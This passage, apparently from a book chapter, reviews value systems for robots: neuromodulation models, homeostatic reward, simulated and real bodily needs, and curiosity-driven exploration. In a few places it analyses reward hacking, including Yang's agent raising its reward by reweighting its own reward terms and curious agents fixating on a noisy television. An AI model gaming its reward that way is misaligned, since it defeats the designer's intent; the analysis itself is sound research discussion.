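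Three further neurons, representing acetylcholine and noradrenaline, filtered out repeated events. A single bump cut the bump signal to a quarter of its full strength, and after 25 seconds without another bump it had recovered to about 73%. When Krichmar impaired this filter in an earlier version of the robot, irrelevant events made the robot switch behaviour constantly.

Dopamine and serotonin also had background levels, which acted somewhat like a mood. Each noteworthy event raised the relevant level by 25%, which then fell back towards 1 at a rate set by a time constant. Serotonin started each run at 2.0, as though the robot were nervous about a new place. With roughly one update per second, after 50 seconds without a noteworthy event it would fall to 1.36 if the time constant were 50, or 1.72 if it were 150.

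Krichmar modelled the experiment on a test in which researchers place a rodent in an open arena. The rodent usually keeps to its nest and the walls before it ventures into the middle. CarlRoomba spent four minutes in a dark plywood arena with its dock in a corner and an object in the centre. About halfway through, the lights came on for 10 seconds. Krichmar ran each setting five times.

| Setting | Dopamine time constant | Serotonin time constant | Behaviour after the light |
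|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50 | 50 | Near dock and walls for 50 seconds; mostly curious by 100 seconds |
| High serotonin | 50 | 150 | Anxious until the end |
| Low serotonin | 50 | 1 | Briefly anxious, then more curious than control |
| High dopamine | 150 | 50 | Anxious response, but more curious than control |
| Low dopamine | 1 | 50 | More anxious than control |

Krichmar also cut the connections that let the model's frontal cortex suppress each neuromodulator after the robot responds to an event. Without the connection to serotonin, CarlRoomba stayed anxious after the light in every run. Without the connection to dopamine, it explored more but still had anxious spells. He attributes the difference to serotonin inhibiting dopamine but not the reverse.

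Krichmar presents the experiment as a test of the hypothesis that high serotonin leads to withdrawn behaviour by suppressing dopamine. It is a weak test because he built both effects into the network and chose its weights by hand. The serotonin neuron excites "follow the wall", so the robot will follow the wall more when serotonin is high. He also writes that the high-serotonin robot "never recovers" from the light, but the run ended about two minutes afterwards. With a time constant of 150, a serotonin level of 2.0 would still be at about 1.45 by then, so the robot might well have recovered in a longer run.

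The comparison with animals is more informative, because the robot and the animals could have behaved differently, and in one case they did. Mice that lack a receptor that restrains serotonin neurons avoid the centre of an arena, as the high-serotonin robot did. Lowering serotonin through diet makes people take more risks, which also matches the robot, but the same treatment made rats more anxious in the open-field test. Krichmar suggests that the treatment lowers serotonin by only about 40% in rats, against 80–90% in people, and that a milder change to the robot might remove the conflict, but he left that experiment for later.

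### Too little and too much dopamine

Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, used a small table-top robot to study how simulated dopamine affects how cleanly a robot chooses between actions. The robot behaves roughly like a hungry rat in an unfamiliar box. It searches for foil-covered cylinders that stand for food and carries them to lit corners, where it deposits them. Its internal "hunger" signal rises with time and falls when it deposits a cylinder, while its "fear" signal fades as it spends time in the arena.

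Five actions compete for the robot's wheels and gripper. Each has a salience, a weighted sum of what the robot senses and its current hunger and fear, with weights that the researchers tuned by hand. The model of the basal ganglia holds all five actions back by default, and it releases the one with the highest salience by lifting the inhibition on it. The degree of release is

release = 1 − (remaining inhibition ÷ inhibition when no action is competing)

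limited to values between 0 and 1. An action under full inhibition has a release of 0, and one whose inhibition has dropped to a quarter of the resting level has a release of 0.75.

A number λ between 0 and 1 represents simulated dopamine. The model multiplies the inputs to neurons that promote the release of actions by 1 + λ, and the inputs to neurons that hold actions back by 1 − λ. At λ = 0.2, the factors are 1.2 and 0.8, and earlier studies had found that the model selects actions well around this level. At λ = 0.5, they are 1.5 and 0.5, which favours release so strongly that the model can select several actions at once. This becomes increasingly common from about λ = 0.4.

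With too little dopamine, the robot slowed down, and at very low levels it could not start moving. Stronger sensory or motivational input partly relieved this. With too much dopamine, actions that had lost the competition for selection still partly influenced the robot's movements. For example, if picking up a cylinder had a release of 1 and following a wall had 0.3, the wheels would receive part of a wall-following command while the gripper was closing. High levels could also make the robot switch between behaviours more often. At either extreme, its foraging sequence could break down, sometimes leaving the robot in what Prescott and colleagues call a "behavioral trap".

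The robot's slowness and failure to start resemble symptoms of Parkinson's disease, in which dopamine is low. This is better evidence than CarlRoomba's anxiety because the slowing came from a circuit modelled on anatomy, not from a rule to move slowly when dopamine is low. The researchers did not model the short bursts of dopamine that many neuroscientists associate with learning, so the robot shows how a background level of dopamine affects choices whose importance someone has already fixed.

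### Evidence about brains and about robots

Krichmar (2010), in *Neurorobotics*, argues that building a complete, behaving model forces a theorist to specify details that are easy to overlook on paper, and to make them consistent. Krichmar (2002), in *Machine Psychology*, starts from the premise that nobody can analyse every level of control, from molecules to movement, in a living animal at once. In a robot's simulated nervous system, however, a researcher can record every unit while the robot behaves.

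Edelman's group started from a single unit in Darwin X that sent signals to the motor system and traced backwards through everything that had caused it to fire. They found a very large number of different routes to the same result. Edelman suggests that the networks of living animals may have this redundancy too. That hypothesis is reasonable to test in animals, but the redundancy in Darwin X could also come from the way the group generated the model's connections.

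These robots generally show that a mechanism is sufficient for a behaviour, but the brain may produce the same behaviour differently. Removing a part, as Sporns et al. did with acquired value, gives stronger evidence because it shows what that part contributes in a working system. The result applies to animals only if their value systems also learn from the sensory areas in this way.

The strongest claim of practical success for this approach comes from robot football. Edelman's group built a player on a Segway scooter base for a 2005 competition and won all five games against a Carnegie Mellon University team whose Segway used conventional artificial intelligence. Edelman credits the wins largely to the robot's ability to learn from experience before the game. But the robot also had programmed reflexes and differed from its opponent in many other ways, so the five wins are weak evidence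 that the value system helped.

The laboratory tasks are too easy to show whether brain-like controllers have an advantage. Darwin VII needed about 10 tastes to learn what a program that could already tell stripes from blobs would learn with a two-entry table and one taste of each. Krichmar argues for brain-like controllers because ordinary reinforcement learning, in his view, concentrates on expected reward and neglects attention, novelty and threat. CarlRoomba handles all of these with a network of 12 neurons, but Krichmar chose in advance what would count as novel or threatening.

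A builder can still borrow mechanisms from the brain without copying all of it. A single broadcast signal can train vision, hearing and movement together, without a separate teacher for each. If the inputs to that signal can change through learning, the robot keeps avoiding hazards it no longer touches. A background signal level that starts high and decays makes a robot cautious in a new place and bolder later. Krichmar thinks this may be a sensible default for robots generally. Prescott and colleagues' results are a warning that builders need to set such levels carefully.

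## Can bodily needs serve as a robot's values?

Several groups have built value systems around what a robot's body needs to keep running, because a flat battery or an overheated motor stops a robot regardless of what its designers chose. In Darwin VII, by contrast, the designers chose arbitrarily which blocks counted as tasting good, and gripping the wrong one did the robot no harm.

The idea comes from homeostasis, the process by which an animal keeps internal variables such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. The psychologist Clark Hull based his theory of drive reduction on homeostasis. In this theory, which dominated research on motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, an animal learns to repeat whatever reduces a drive.

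### Reward as a fall in distance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned Hull's idea into a reward that a learning algorithm can use. They treat each internal variable as one dimension of a space. The body's current state is a point in that space, its preferred state (the set point) is another, and the drive is a kind of distance between them:

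drive = (|error 1|ⁿ + |error 2|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Each error is the gap between a variable and its preferred level. The numbers n and m determine how the errors combine into the drive. When both equal 2, the drive is the straight-line distance between the variables' current and preferred levels. The reward for an event is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

Suppose the corridor robot has two needs, energy and a safe motor temperature, both measured on a scale where 1 is a very large error. Its energy is short by 0.4 and its temperature is off by 0.1, so its drive is √(0.4² + 0.1²), or about 0.41. After it charges for a while, its energy is short by only 0.1, but charging has warmed its motor, so its temperature is off by 0.2. The new drive is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.22, and the reward is 0.19. If the motor had not warmed up, the reward for the same charge would have been 0.27.

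This definition supplies the rewards that Q-learning takes as given. Keramati and Gutkin point out that theories of conditioning tend to be circular, with animals seeking reward and reward defined as whatever animals seek. A researcher can measure whether body temperature is stable independently of what the animal seeks.

They also prove that an agent that maximises this reward keeps its body as close to the set point as it can over time, provided that it discounts the future. For a robot that runs indefinitely in discrete steps, the result follows from rearranging a sum:

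total discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

Here γ is the discount from the Q-learning formula, and the last term covers every step after the start. The robot can't change its starting drive, so it can collect more reward only by keeping its later drive low.

Without discounting, the successive rewards cancel, so the total depends only on the first and last states. A robot whose drive climbed from 0.4 to 0.9 and returned to 0.4 would score −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, the same as a robot whose drive fell from 0.4 to 0.1 and returned. With a discount of 0.9, the dangerous route through 0.9 scores −0.05 and the safe route through 0.1 scores 0.03.

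### What the shape of the drive does

Keramati and Gutkin get more lifelike behaviour by making n larger than m and both larger than 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single need is the square of its error. Charging the battery by 0.1 then gives a reward of 0.07 when it is short by 0.4, but only 0.03 when it is short by 0.2, so energy is worth more to a robot that has less of it.

The same shape makes the robot cautious. If it starts with an energy deficit of 0.4, a dock that reliably supplies 0.2 gives it a reward of 0.12. A faulty dock that supplies 0.4 half the time and nothing otherwise provides the same energy on average, but an average reward of only 0.08.

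One need can also reduce the value of satisfying another. Even with ordinary Euclidean distance, cutting an energy shortfall from 0.4 to 0.1 gives a reward of 0.30 when the temperature is ideal but only 0.13 when it is off by 0.5. Keramati and Gutkin cite animal experiments with the same pattern, in which hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

Their theory also answers some old objections to Hull. He could not explain why a light that predicts food becomes attractive, since the light reduces no drive. With a value function, the light acquires value because it predicts food, just as turning the corner acquired value for the corridor robot. Hull also had trouble explaining why animals prepare for a need before it arises. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that received a cue an hour before an injection of alcohol lowered its body temperature. It learned to start warming itself at the cue, because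 that kept the later deviation small. *Gradual proactive regulation of body state by reinforcement learning of homeostasis*, a 2025 preprint, argues that existing models of this kind can't adjust such a response gradually from trial to trial.

A third objection is that food injected into a vein reduces hunger but isn't rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates from taste how much a food will reduce the drive, and uses that estimate as the reward. This lets the animal learn before it has digested the food, but the estimate can be wrong, as with saccharin. A robot that rewarded itself for the click of a charging contact would make the same mistake if the dock had no power.

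A broader problem, raised in peer review at eLife, which published the theory, is that people overeat and take drugs, though neither keeps the body stable. Keramati and Gutkin's model of overeating adds a fixed bonus to the reward for very tasty food. With this bonus, their simulated agents ate past the set point and stayed above it. This reproduces overeating, but only by adding a motive unrelated to homeostasis, so the objection largely stands.

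Adding a bonus to a robot's drive-based reward can make it charge past its preferred level. Suppose the drive is the square of the difference between the robot's charge and that level, and the robot charges in steps of 0.1 and looks one step ahead. If an engineer adds a bonus of 0.05 for each charging step to encourage docking, the robot will keep charging until it is about 0.2 above its preferred level.

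A robot also needs a way to learn that a dead battery is bad without letting its own battery die. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent began 30 units from its set point and moved one unit at a time. It never strayed more than 40 units from the set point in a million steps, because long runs in the wrong direction are improbable and each wrong step brings an immediate penalty. Among 100,000 such agents, each running for 1,500 steps, the largest deviation was 61 units. This is reassuring if the body changes gradually and the fatal limit is well beyond 61, but it doesn't help with a hazard like a staircase, where one wrong step may destroy the robot.

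### Robots with simulated needs

Roboticists have given robots drives since at least the late 1990s, when Cynthia Breazeal built Kismet, an expressive robot head, at MIT. Kismet had drives for social contact, stimulation and rest. Each had a comfortable middle range, so Kismet tried to attract people when it was alone and withdrew when they crowded it. In 2006 George Konidaris and Andrew Barto described a motivational system that put a robot's drives on a common scale and let their priorities change during the robot's lifetime. A robot in a building with few charging docks, for example, could come to give energy a higher priority.

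Lola Cañamero's early work used a simulated newborn whose needs and emotions drove its actions, with artificial hormones to regulate them. Her later work with colleagues added stress and pleasure. In *Hedonic Value* (2013), Cos, Cañamero and colleagues note that artificial agents typically learn from a reward given by the environment. They argue for agents that adjust the value of a reward to their internal state, as Keramati and Gutkin's do.

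The most detailed recent example is Mini, a tabletop companion robot for older people. In *A Bio-Inspired Dopamine Model for Robots with Autonomous Decision-Making*, Maroto-Gómez, Burguete-Alventosa and colleagues (2024) gave it four deficits, each on a scale of 0 to 100: hunger, thirst, fatigue and boredom. Hunger and thirst grow fastest. Eating or drinking reduces the relevant deficit by 10 units, sleeping by 8 and playing by 6. Mini acts only on deficits above 20, and only when it detects what it needs, such as a "broccoli" tag, read by radio, for eating, darkness for sleeping or a person for playing.

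The researchers trained Mini in simulation for 1,000 rounds to learn which action suited which situation. They used a model of dopamine in which the signal gradually moves from the reward to the cue that predicts it. When the simulated robot was both hungry and bored, the signal for eating was clearly stronger than the one for playing.

The researchers then tested the trained system on the real robot, Mini, for 300 seconds. Mini told a person sitting in front of it what it needed, and the person could hand over the tags. Mini's "well-being", defined as 100 minus the average deficit, rose from 50 to around 90.

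That score is less impressive than it sounds, because the robot ignores any deficit below 20. If a helpful person keeps supplying what it asks for, the deficits should end up spread between 0 and 20, so their average would be about 10 and the well-being about 90. The test included no comparison with a simple rule such as "ask for whatever is lowest", which might have scored as well. An average can also hide one urgent need. Four deficits of 10 give a well-being of 90, but so does one deficit of 40 with three of 0. Keramati and Gutkin's distance distinguishes these cases, because it is 20 for the first and 40 for the second.

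*Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (2024) describes a humanoid robot, Reachy, that also depends on a person to meet its needs. These needs are thirst, hunger and curiosity, and Reachy expresses the most urgent one with a two-syllable babble. The person learns by trial and error whether the sound means a drink, a cookie or a toy, and Reachy responds to correct choices with a different gesture for each item.

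All of these needs are pretend. If nobody feeds Mini its broccoli, a number in its software changes, but the machine is unharmed. Pretend needs can make a robot's behaviour easier for people to understand, and they give people a reason to look after it. But they lack the main advantage that bodily needs have over Darwin VII's tastes, because the designer again decides what counts as harm.

### Robots with real needs

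A walking robot needs to keep its motors cool. They warm up under load, and a protection system shuts them off when they get too hot. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave the walking controller the motor temperatures as an input and added reward terms for respecting thermal limits. With a controller of this type, a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog, walked for over 13 minutes carrying a 3 kg load, whereas a controller without the thermal correction overheated the motors in about five.

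This is better evidence than Mini's well-being score, because a motor can overheat regardless of how the software represents it. But temperature is only part of these robots' reward. An engineer still chose walking as the task, and the bodily need limits how the robot walks.

In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) argue that a robot could learn its whole repertoire of behaviour as a by-product of keeping its internal state stable, without any reward from outside its body. In simulation, agents that had to find food learned to move their whole bodies because they couldn't otherwise reach it. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) had earlier compared several ways of defining a homeostatic reward in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, and found that rewarding the fall in drive worked best. The 2025 article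 cites a 2024 preprint by Yoshida, Hoshinori Kanazawa and Yasuo Kuniyoshi as evidence that the approach can run on real hardware.

*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) makes a similar proposal for artificial intelligence in general, using estimates of the system's internal state as both the main reward and a control on learning. An engineer would still have to define the "internal environment". Motor temperature and battery charge are obvious candidates for a quadruped, but it is much less clear what the body of a program running in a data centre would be. Yoshida (2025) also notes that models of decision-making usually introduce rewards as free parameters, and that researchers still disagree about what an autonomous agent's rewards are based on.

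### When needs conflict

A robot with several needs must decide which to serve. Suppose the corridor robot's energy is short by 0.5 and its temperature is 0.4 too high. It can do one of three things:

| Action | Energy shortfall afterwards | Temperature error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Use a fast dock | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Use a slow dock in a cool room | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Stand under an air vent | 0.5 | 0.05 |

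A weighted sum multiplies the improvement in each need by a weight for that need's importance and adds the results. With equal weights of 0.5, the slow dock scores 0.25, the vent 0.175 and the fast dock 0.15, so the robot goes to the slow dock. It would also choose the slow dock here if it used Keramati and Gutkin's distance.

Under a winner-take-all rule, only the largest need determines what the robot does. Energy is the largest need, so the robot uses the fast dock and overheats further.

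A strict hierarchy fixes the priority of a robot's needs in advance. If temperature ranks above energy, the robot will stay under a vent to regulate its temperature even as its battery runs down.

A robot that uses a weighted sum can neglect its own survival, because a large enough gain elsewhere will outweigh an almost empty battery. A robot that follows a winner-take-all rule can waste energy going back and forth between two places, because partly meeting one need leaves the other as the larger one. A strict hierarchy prevents both problems, but the robot may never get to its lower needs.

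Mini and Reachy use winner-take-all rules. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, a review, describes a common version in which a need below its activation level produces no motivation. Above that level, the motivation equals the need plus a bonus for a relevant stimulus. With an activation level of 20, a robot with a hunger of 30 and a boredom of 25 will look for food when it is alone. If a person comes into view and adds 10 to the motivation to play, that motivation rises to 35 and the robot plays instead. The activation level keeps small needs from constantly interrupting the robot's behavior, and the bonus lets the robot act on opportunities.

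Strict hierarchies are common in older robots. Yang notes that most behaviour-based robots, which run many simple behaviours at once, coordinate them by a fixed order of priority. Rodney Brooks's subsumption architecture, for example, stacks behaviours in layers, and an engineer can add a layer on top without changing those below. A fixed order makes the robot fast and fairly easy to test, but it can't adapt to a building where charging docks are scarce.

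Some conflicts are easier to settle over time than at a single moment. Yoshida and colleagues note that an agent that learns to predict its needs can accept a larger error now to reduce the total error over time, as a body does when it runs a fever to fight an infection. The corridor robot might learn to use the fast dock and then cool down. Yoshida and colleagues also describe a design by Zack Dulberg and colleagues in which separate sub-agents each learn to satisfy one need and compete to choose the next action. In simulations, this design was more efficient than a single learner in complex environments.

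### Yang's hierarchy of needs

Yang has proposed letting the robot learn how much each need matters. Yang (2024), in *Innate-Values-driven Reinforcement Learning Based Cognitive Modeling*, starts from Maslow's hierarchy of needs, in which people generally attend to food and safety before recognition and achievement. The reward at each step is a weighted sum:

reward = n₁u₁ + n₂u₂ + … + nₖuₖ

Each u, called a utility, is what the agent has just gained or lost in one category, and each n is the weight of the corresponding need. Yang's agent learns these weights along with its actions, whereas in most weighted sums the designer chooses them. One version, IV-DQN, extends Q-learning by estimating the value of every combination of action and weights and usually picking the combination with the highest estimate. The other, IV-A2C, trains one neural network to choose actions, another to choose weights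 and a third to estimate utilities.

Yang tested both in VIZDoom, a research platform based on the shooting game *Doom*. Health and ammunition represented basic and safety needs, rewards from the environment (such as time alive) represented recognition, and enemies killed represented achievement. Every weight started at 0.25, and Yang kept the weights fixed at that value for the standard algorithms used for comparison.

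In two of the four scenarios, the agent defends a position for as long as it can. In the third it fights in an open arena, and in the fourth it runs down a corridor past three pairs of monsters to reach a green vest. Yang reports the scores only as plots. IV-DQN had the best average score in the arena, and IV-A2C had the best in the other three scenarios.

In the arena and both defence scenarios, IV-A2C learned a weight of about 1 for kills and about 0 for health, ammunition and environmental rewards. In the corridor, it learned weights of about 0.6 for reaching the vest and 0.4 for kills. Yang compares the agent to a brave hero in the arena and defence scenarios and to a military spy in the corridor.

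A simpler explanation is that the agent raises its reward by changing how the reward is calculated. Suppose that in a typical step it loses 0.2 of health and 0.1 of ammunition, and gains 0.1 from the environment and 0.4 from kills. With equal weights, its reward is 0.05. If it moves all the weight to kills, its reward rises to 0.4 even though its behaviour is the same. Both of Yang's algorithms adjust the weights to increase expected reward, so they shift weight towards whichever need is easiest to satisfy and away from those that are going badly. A fair comparison with the standard algorithms would use a measure that doesn't depend on any algorithm's weights, such as survival time.

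The result also reverses Maslow's hierarchy, since achievement ends up with all the weight and safety with none. That does little harm in *Doom*, where killing the monsters is also the best way to stay healthy. A real robot that learned to give its own damage a weight of 0 would soon need expensive repairs. Yang calls these weights "innate values", but only the list of four utilities, which Yang chose, is innate. Yang found that this choice strongly affected how fast the agents learned, and that poorly chosen utilities made the weights swing widely.

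The tests were entirely in simulation, where an agent can die thousands of times, restart with full health each time, and track its health exactly. A robot has to estimate its condition from imperfect sensors and can't learn by making many fatal mistakes. Yang leaves trials on real robots for future work.

### Avoiding surprise

Friston's free-energy principle replaces reward with expectation. An organism that survives spends most of its time in a small set of states, such as having a body temperature near 37°C. Other states are improbable for that kind of organism, and the "surprise" of a state is −ln p, where p is the state's probability. An agent that keeps its surprise low will therefore stay within the conditions it needs to live. Since it usually can't calculate surprise directly, it minimises free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise.

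Keramati and Gutkin argue that the drive in their model is equivalent to surprise if the probability of a state is proportional to e^(−drive). In the charging example, the drive fell from 0.41 to 0.22. The robot's new state is then e^0.19, or about 1.21, times as probable as the old one, and the reward of 0.19 is the amount by which surprise fell. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* draws a similar connection between motivated learning in the basal ganglia and minimising surprise. To reach the preferred state, Keramati and Gutkin's agent still has to compute a reward and learn from it, while reward is redundant in Friston's account.

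Critics have raised the "dark-room problem" against Friston. If an agent's only goal is to avoid surprise, it should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing there will surprise it, but animals don't do this.

Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that surprise depends on what the agent expects, and animals don't expect to sit in the dark. An animal's model of itself includes being fed and moving around. As it gets hungrier in the dark room, its state becomes less probable under that model, so leaving is less surprising than staying.

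The reply works, but it builds the values into the robot's expectations. A robot based on this principle will leave the room only if its designer, or some process such as simulated evolution, has given it a model in which it is usually charged and active. The expectation of being charged then functions as a set point for the battery. The account may be useful because it handles perception and action with the same mathematics, but the designer still has to choose what the robot should want.

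If the dark room contains a charging dock, hunger no longer makes the robot leave, and only its expectation of being active does. A drive-based robot has the same problem even in a well-lit corridor. Once it is charged and cool, its drive is 0, and leaving the dock uses energy, which brings a negative reward. If energy and temperature are its only values, its best option is to stay on the dock permanently. Kismet's drive for stimulation, Mini's boredom and Reachy's curiosity avoid this problem by adding a need that a dock can't satisfy.

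## What does a robot learn when it values novelty?

A robot that values novelty has a reason to leave its dock, because the view there stops earning reward once the robot can predict it. The idea that exploration can be its own reward comes from psychology. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) cites the psychologist Robert White, who argued that needs such as food and bodily safety can't explain how much animals explore.

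A designer who wants a robot to value novelty has to express novelty as a number. Huang and Weng did this for SAIL, a human-sized robot with two cameras for eyes. Huang (2005) claims in *Developmental Learning with Applications to Attention, Task Transfer and User Presence Detection* that SAIL's value system was the first in a robot to combine novelty with reinforcement learning. The claim is safest if limited to physical robots, because Huang and Weng describe a very similar earlier design by Ogmen that had run only in a simple simulation.

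### How SAIL measures novelty

SAIL's memory stores situations that the robot has met, along with the sensation it expects after each possible action. At every step, SAIL finds the stored situation most like the current one, acts, and compares the expected sensation with the actual one:

novelty = √( average of (predicted − actual)² ÷ (usual error)² )

The average covers every input, such as every pixel. Suppose SAIL had only two inputs. It predicts brightness levels of 0.5 and 0.2 but receives 0.8 and 0.3, and its usual error for each is 0.1. The first error is three times the usual size and the second is the usual size, so the novelty is √((9 + 1) ÷ 2), or about 2.2.

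After each comparison, SAIL moves its stored prediction towards what it has just sensed, so an unchanging view becomes less novel the longer the robot looks at it. This resembles habituation, the fading of an animal's response to a repeated stimulus.

SAIL's total reward also includes the trainer's "good" and "bad" buttons:

reward = a × punishment + b × praise + (1 − a − b) × novelty

Huang and Weng give punishment the largest weight and novelty the smallest, because punishment typically changes an animal's behaviour faster than other reinforcers do. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, a punishment contributes −0.5, praise contributes 0.3 and a novelty of 1 contributes 0.2. Novelty can still outweigh the trainer's feedback, because the trainer's buttons are limited to 1 and −1 but novelty has no upper limit. With these weights, a novelty above 2.5 would outweigh a punishment.

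Q-learning then turns this combined reward into action values. To keep up with events in real time, SAIL updates these values only for situations it has visited recently.

### Boredom, a toy and a trainer

Huang and Weng first tested the system in simulation. The robot had seven viewing angles and three actions: keep looking, turn its head 30 degrees left, or turn it 30 degrees right. They gave "keep looking" an initial value of 1 and the two turns a value of 0.

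When nothing in the scene moved, the robot learned to predict the result of every action. After about 300 steps, all the action values had fallen to about 0 and the robot chose actions at random. If looking brings no novelty but is still the best available action, each Q-learning update changes its value from Q to 0.2 × Q + 0.8 × 0.9 × Q, which is 0.92 × Q. A value of 1 therefore drops below 0.1 after 28 updates.

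Huang and Weng then added a toy. Whenever the robot faced the centre, the simulator showed it one of several pictures of the toy at random. The action "keep looking" still had a positive value there, and the robot chose it most often. When a trainer punished the robot for looking at the toy and praised it for turning right, it came to turn right almost every time.

The robot spent most of its time looking at the toy because the toy was the one part of its world that it couldn't learn to predict. If the pictures had followed a fixed order, the robot could have learned the order and looked away. Dividing by the usual error doesn't solve this problem. The prediction error for a pixel that changes at random stays at about its usual size, so the pixel's term in the formula stays near 1 on average however long the robot watches.

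On the physical robot, Huang and Weng let SAIL look around for about five minutes, then moved a toy in front of it and praised it for continuing to look. The value of looking rose to about 1, the values of turning fell to about 0, and SAIL watched the toy for about 20 steps. When they moved the toy to the left, SAIL mostly turned left. But the toy and the praise came together, so this test doesn't separate the effect of novelty from the effect of praise.

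In a second test, Huang and Weng moved a toy for the first 200 steps, and looking at it acquired the highest value for their robot, SAIL. At step 205 they punished SAIL for looking, and the value of looking became negative. They also praised SAIL for turning either way, but more for turning left, which ended up with the highest value.

SAIL also changed its learning rate, which started at 0.9 and dropped to about 0.3 when the trainer gave rewards. After three updates, 0.1% of an old estimate remains at a rate of 0.9, compared with about 34% at 0.3. The effects of praise and punishment therefore last much longer than those of novelty. This is a simple case of Begum and Karray's value-based learning.

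### A robot in an infant experiment

Chen and Weng, in *Developmental Learning*, used the same measure of novelty, without praise or punishment, to question a well-known finding about infants. In the original experiment, five-month-old infants watched a screen rotate like a drawbridge, sometimes with a box behind it. In the "possible" event, the screen turned 120 degrees and stopped at the box. In the "impossible" event, it turned the full 180 degrees, as if the box weren't there. They looked longer at the impossible event. Baillargeon and her colleagues took this as evidence that infants already know hidden objects continue to exist.

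Chen and Weng trained SAIL separately in different surroundings for about 15 minutes a day over four days, which gave them 12 "brains" with different experience. They then showed each one the drawbridge. When the impossible event came first, the robots looked at it for 47 seconds on average, compared with 32.5 seconds for the possible event. With the order reversed, the averages were about 45 and 35 seconds.

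Nobody had programmed SAIL with knowledge of hidden objects, so longer looking alone doesn't show that an infant has it, though the robots' behaviour doesn't show that infants lack it either. Chen and Weng explain that behaviour by a preference for novelty, but a screen that turns further also changes more of the camera image, and the robots may have responded to that change.

### The noisy television

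The random toy in SAIL's simulation is an early case of what researchers now call the noisy-television problem. A robot rewarded for prediction errors will keep watching a source of randomness, because its errors there never fall. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work, which used prediction error directly as a reward.

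A robot that seeks prediction errors can get stuck even without a television. Oudeyer and colleagues suggest that such a robot might discover that it can't predict how it will bounce off a wall, and so keep driving into the wall at speed. The bounce obeys ordinary mechanics, but the robot would need exact knowledge of its own body and the wall to predict it. The robot could damage itself this way without learning anything about bounces.

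In the standard demonstration, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents in 54 simulated environments, rewarding them only for prediction error and not for game score. The agents scored more points than random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how they encoded the screen. Burda and colleagues point out that dying returns an agent to the start of a game, which it can already predict, so a curious agent avoids dying. They also suggest that game designers tend to put new things where a player is making progress.

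Burda and colleagues built a maze with nine rooms and a reward in the last one. Agents trained on this reward alone never found it, while agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that changed the channel at random, learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

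If the reward for an event is its surprise, −ln p, then a television that switches at random among eight channels gives a reward of ln 8, or about 2.1, at every press of the button. This is true even for an agent that knows the odds exactly. But the reward for walking through a maze falls towards 0 as the agent learns its layout. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) calls television-watching reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward without doing what the designer wanted.

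Noise isn't always harmful in practice, and it did not hurt novelty-seeking on Merrick's Lego robot. But Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, still call the problem open. The difficulty is to separate uncertainty that more data would reduce from randomness that no amount of data can remove. They compare several current methods, including these:

| Method | What earns reward | Difficulty with a random screen |
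|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Failing to predict the next input | The error never falls |
| Random network distillation | Failing to predict how a fixed, random network responds to an input | New images can keep earning reward |
| Noise estimation | Prediction error minus the estimated noise | The agent needs a lot of data to estimate the noise |
| Episodic novelty | Distance from the most similar input in recent memory | The designer must make strong assumptions about which inputs are similar |

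Random network distillation can keep an agent from getting stuck watching a television that flips among a few preset pictures, because the agent eventually learns the network's response to each. However, *BAMDP Shaping* notes that a television with an endless supply of new pictures could still keep the agent watching forever.

### Rewarding the fall in error

The earliest solution, which Schmidhuber also proposed, rewards learning progress, the rate at which error falls. Suppose a robot can choose among three activities and has recorded its prediction error for each:

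| Activity | Earlier error | Current error | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a ball | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Looking at a blank wall | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Watching television static | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

A robot that seeks prediction error ends up watching static, where its error is highest. A robot that seeks progress in its predictions pushes a ball instead. When it can predict the ball about as well as it ever will, its progress drops to 0 and it looks for something else to learn. This fits the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's observation that situations of intermediate novelty are the most rewarding.

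The robot has to compare errors within the same activity. If it compares each error with the one before, switching from static to the blank wall looks like progress of 0.85, more than twice its real progress with the ball. Oudeyer and colleagues warn that such a robot would concentrate on sudden switches between activities instead of the activities themselves.

A developmental robot does not start with a list of activities, so Oudeyer and colleagues designed a system, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, that creates its own categories. The robot stores each experience as a set of sensor readings and action settings, and at first all its experiences belong to one region. When a region contains too many experiences, the system divides it in two, choosing the cut that makes the outcomes within each half as similar as possible. Each region has its own predictor and a record of that predictor's errors.

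The system measures progress by comparing a region's average error over about 25 recent attempts with the same average 15 attempts earlier. If the average has fallen from 0.40 to 0.31, the region's progress is 0.09. The robot usually picks the action whose region has the most progress, but it sometimes acts at random, which gives it new data about regions it has rarely tried lately.

Hou and colleagues use a more recent version of the same principle. A second neural network estimates how large the prediction error would have been before the latest round of learning, and the reward is

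reward = expected log error before learning − log error after learning

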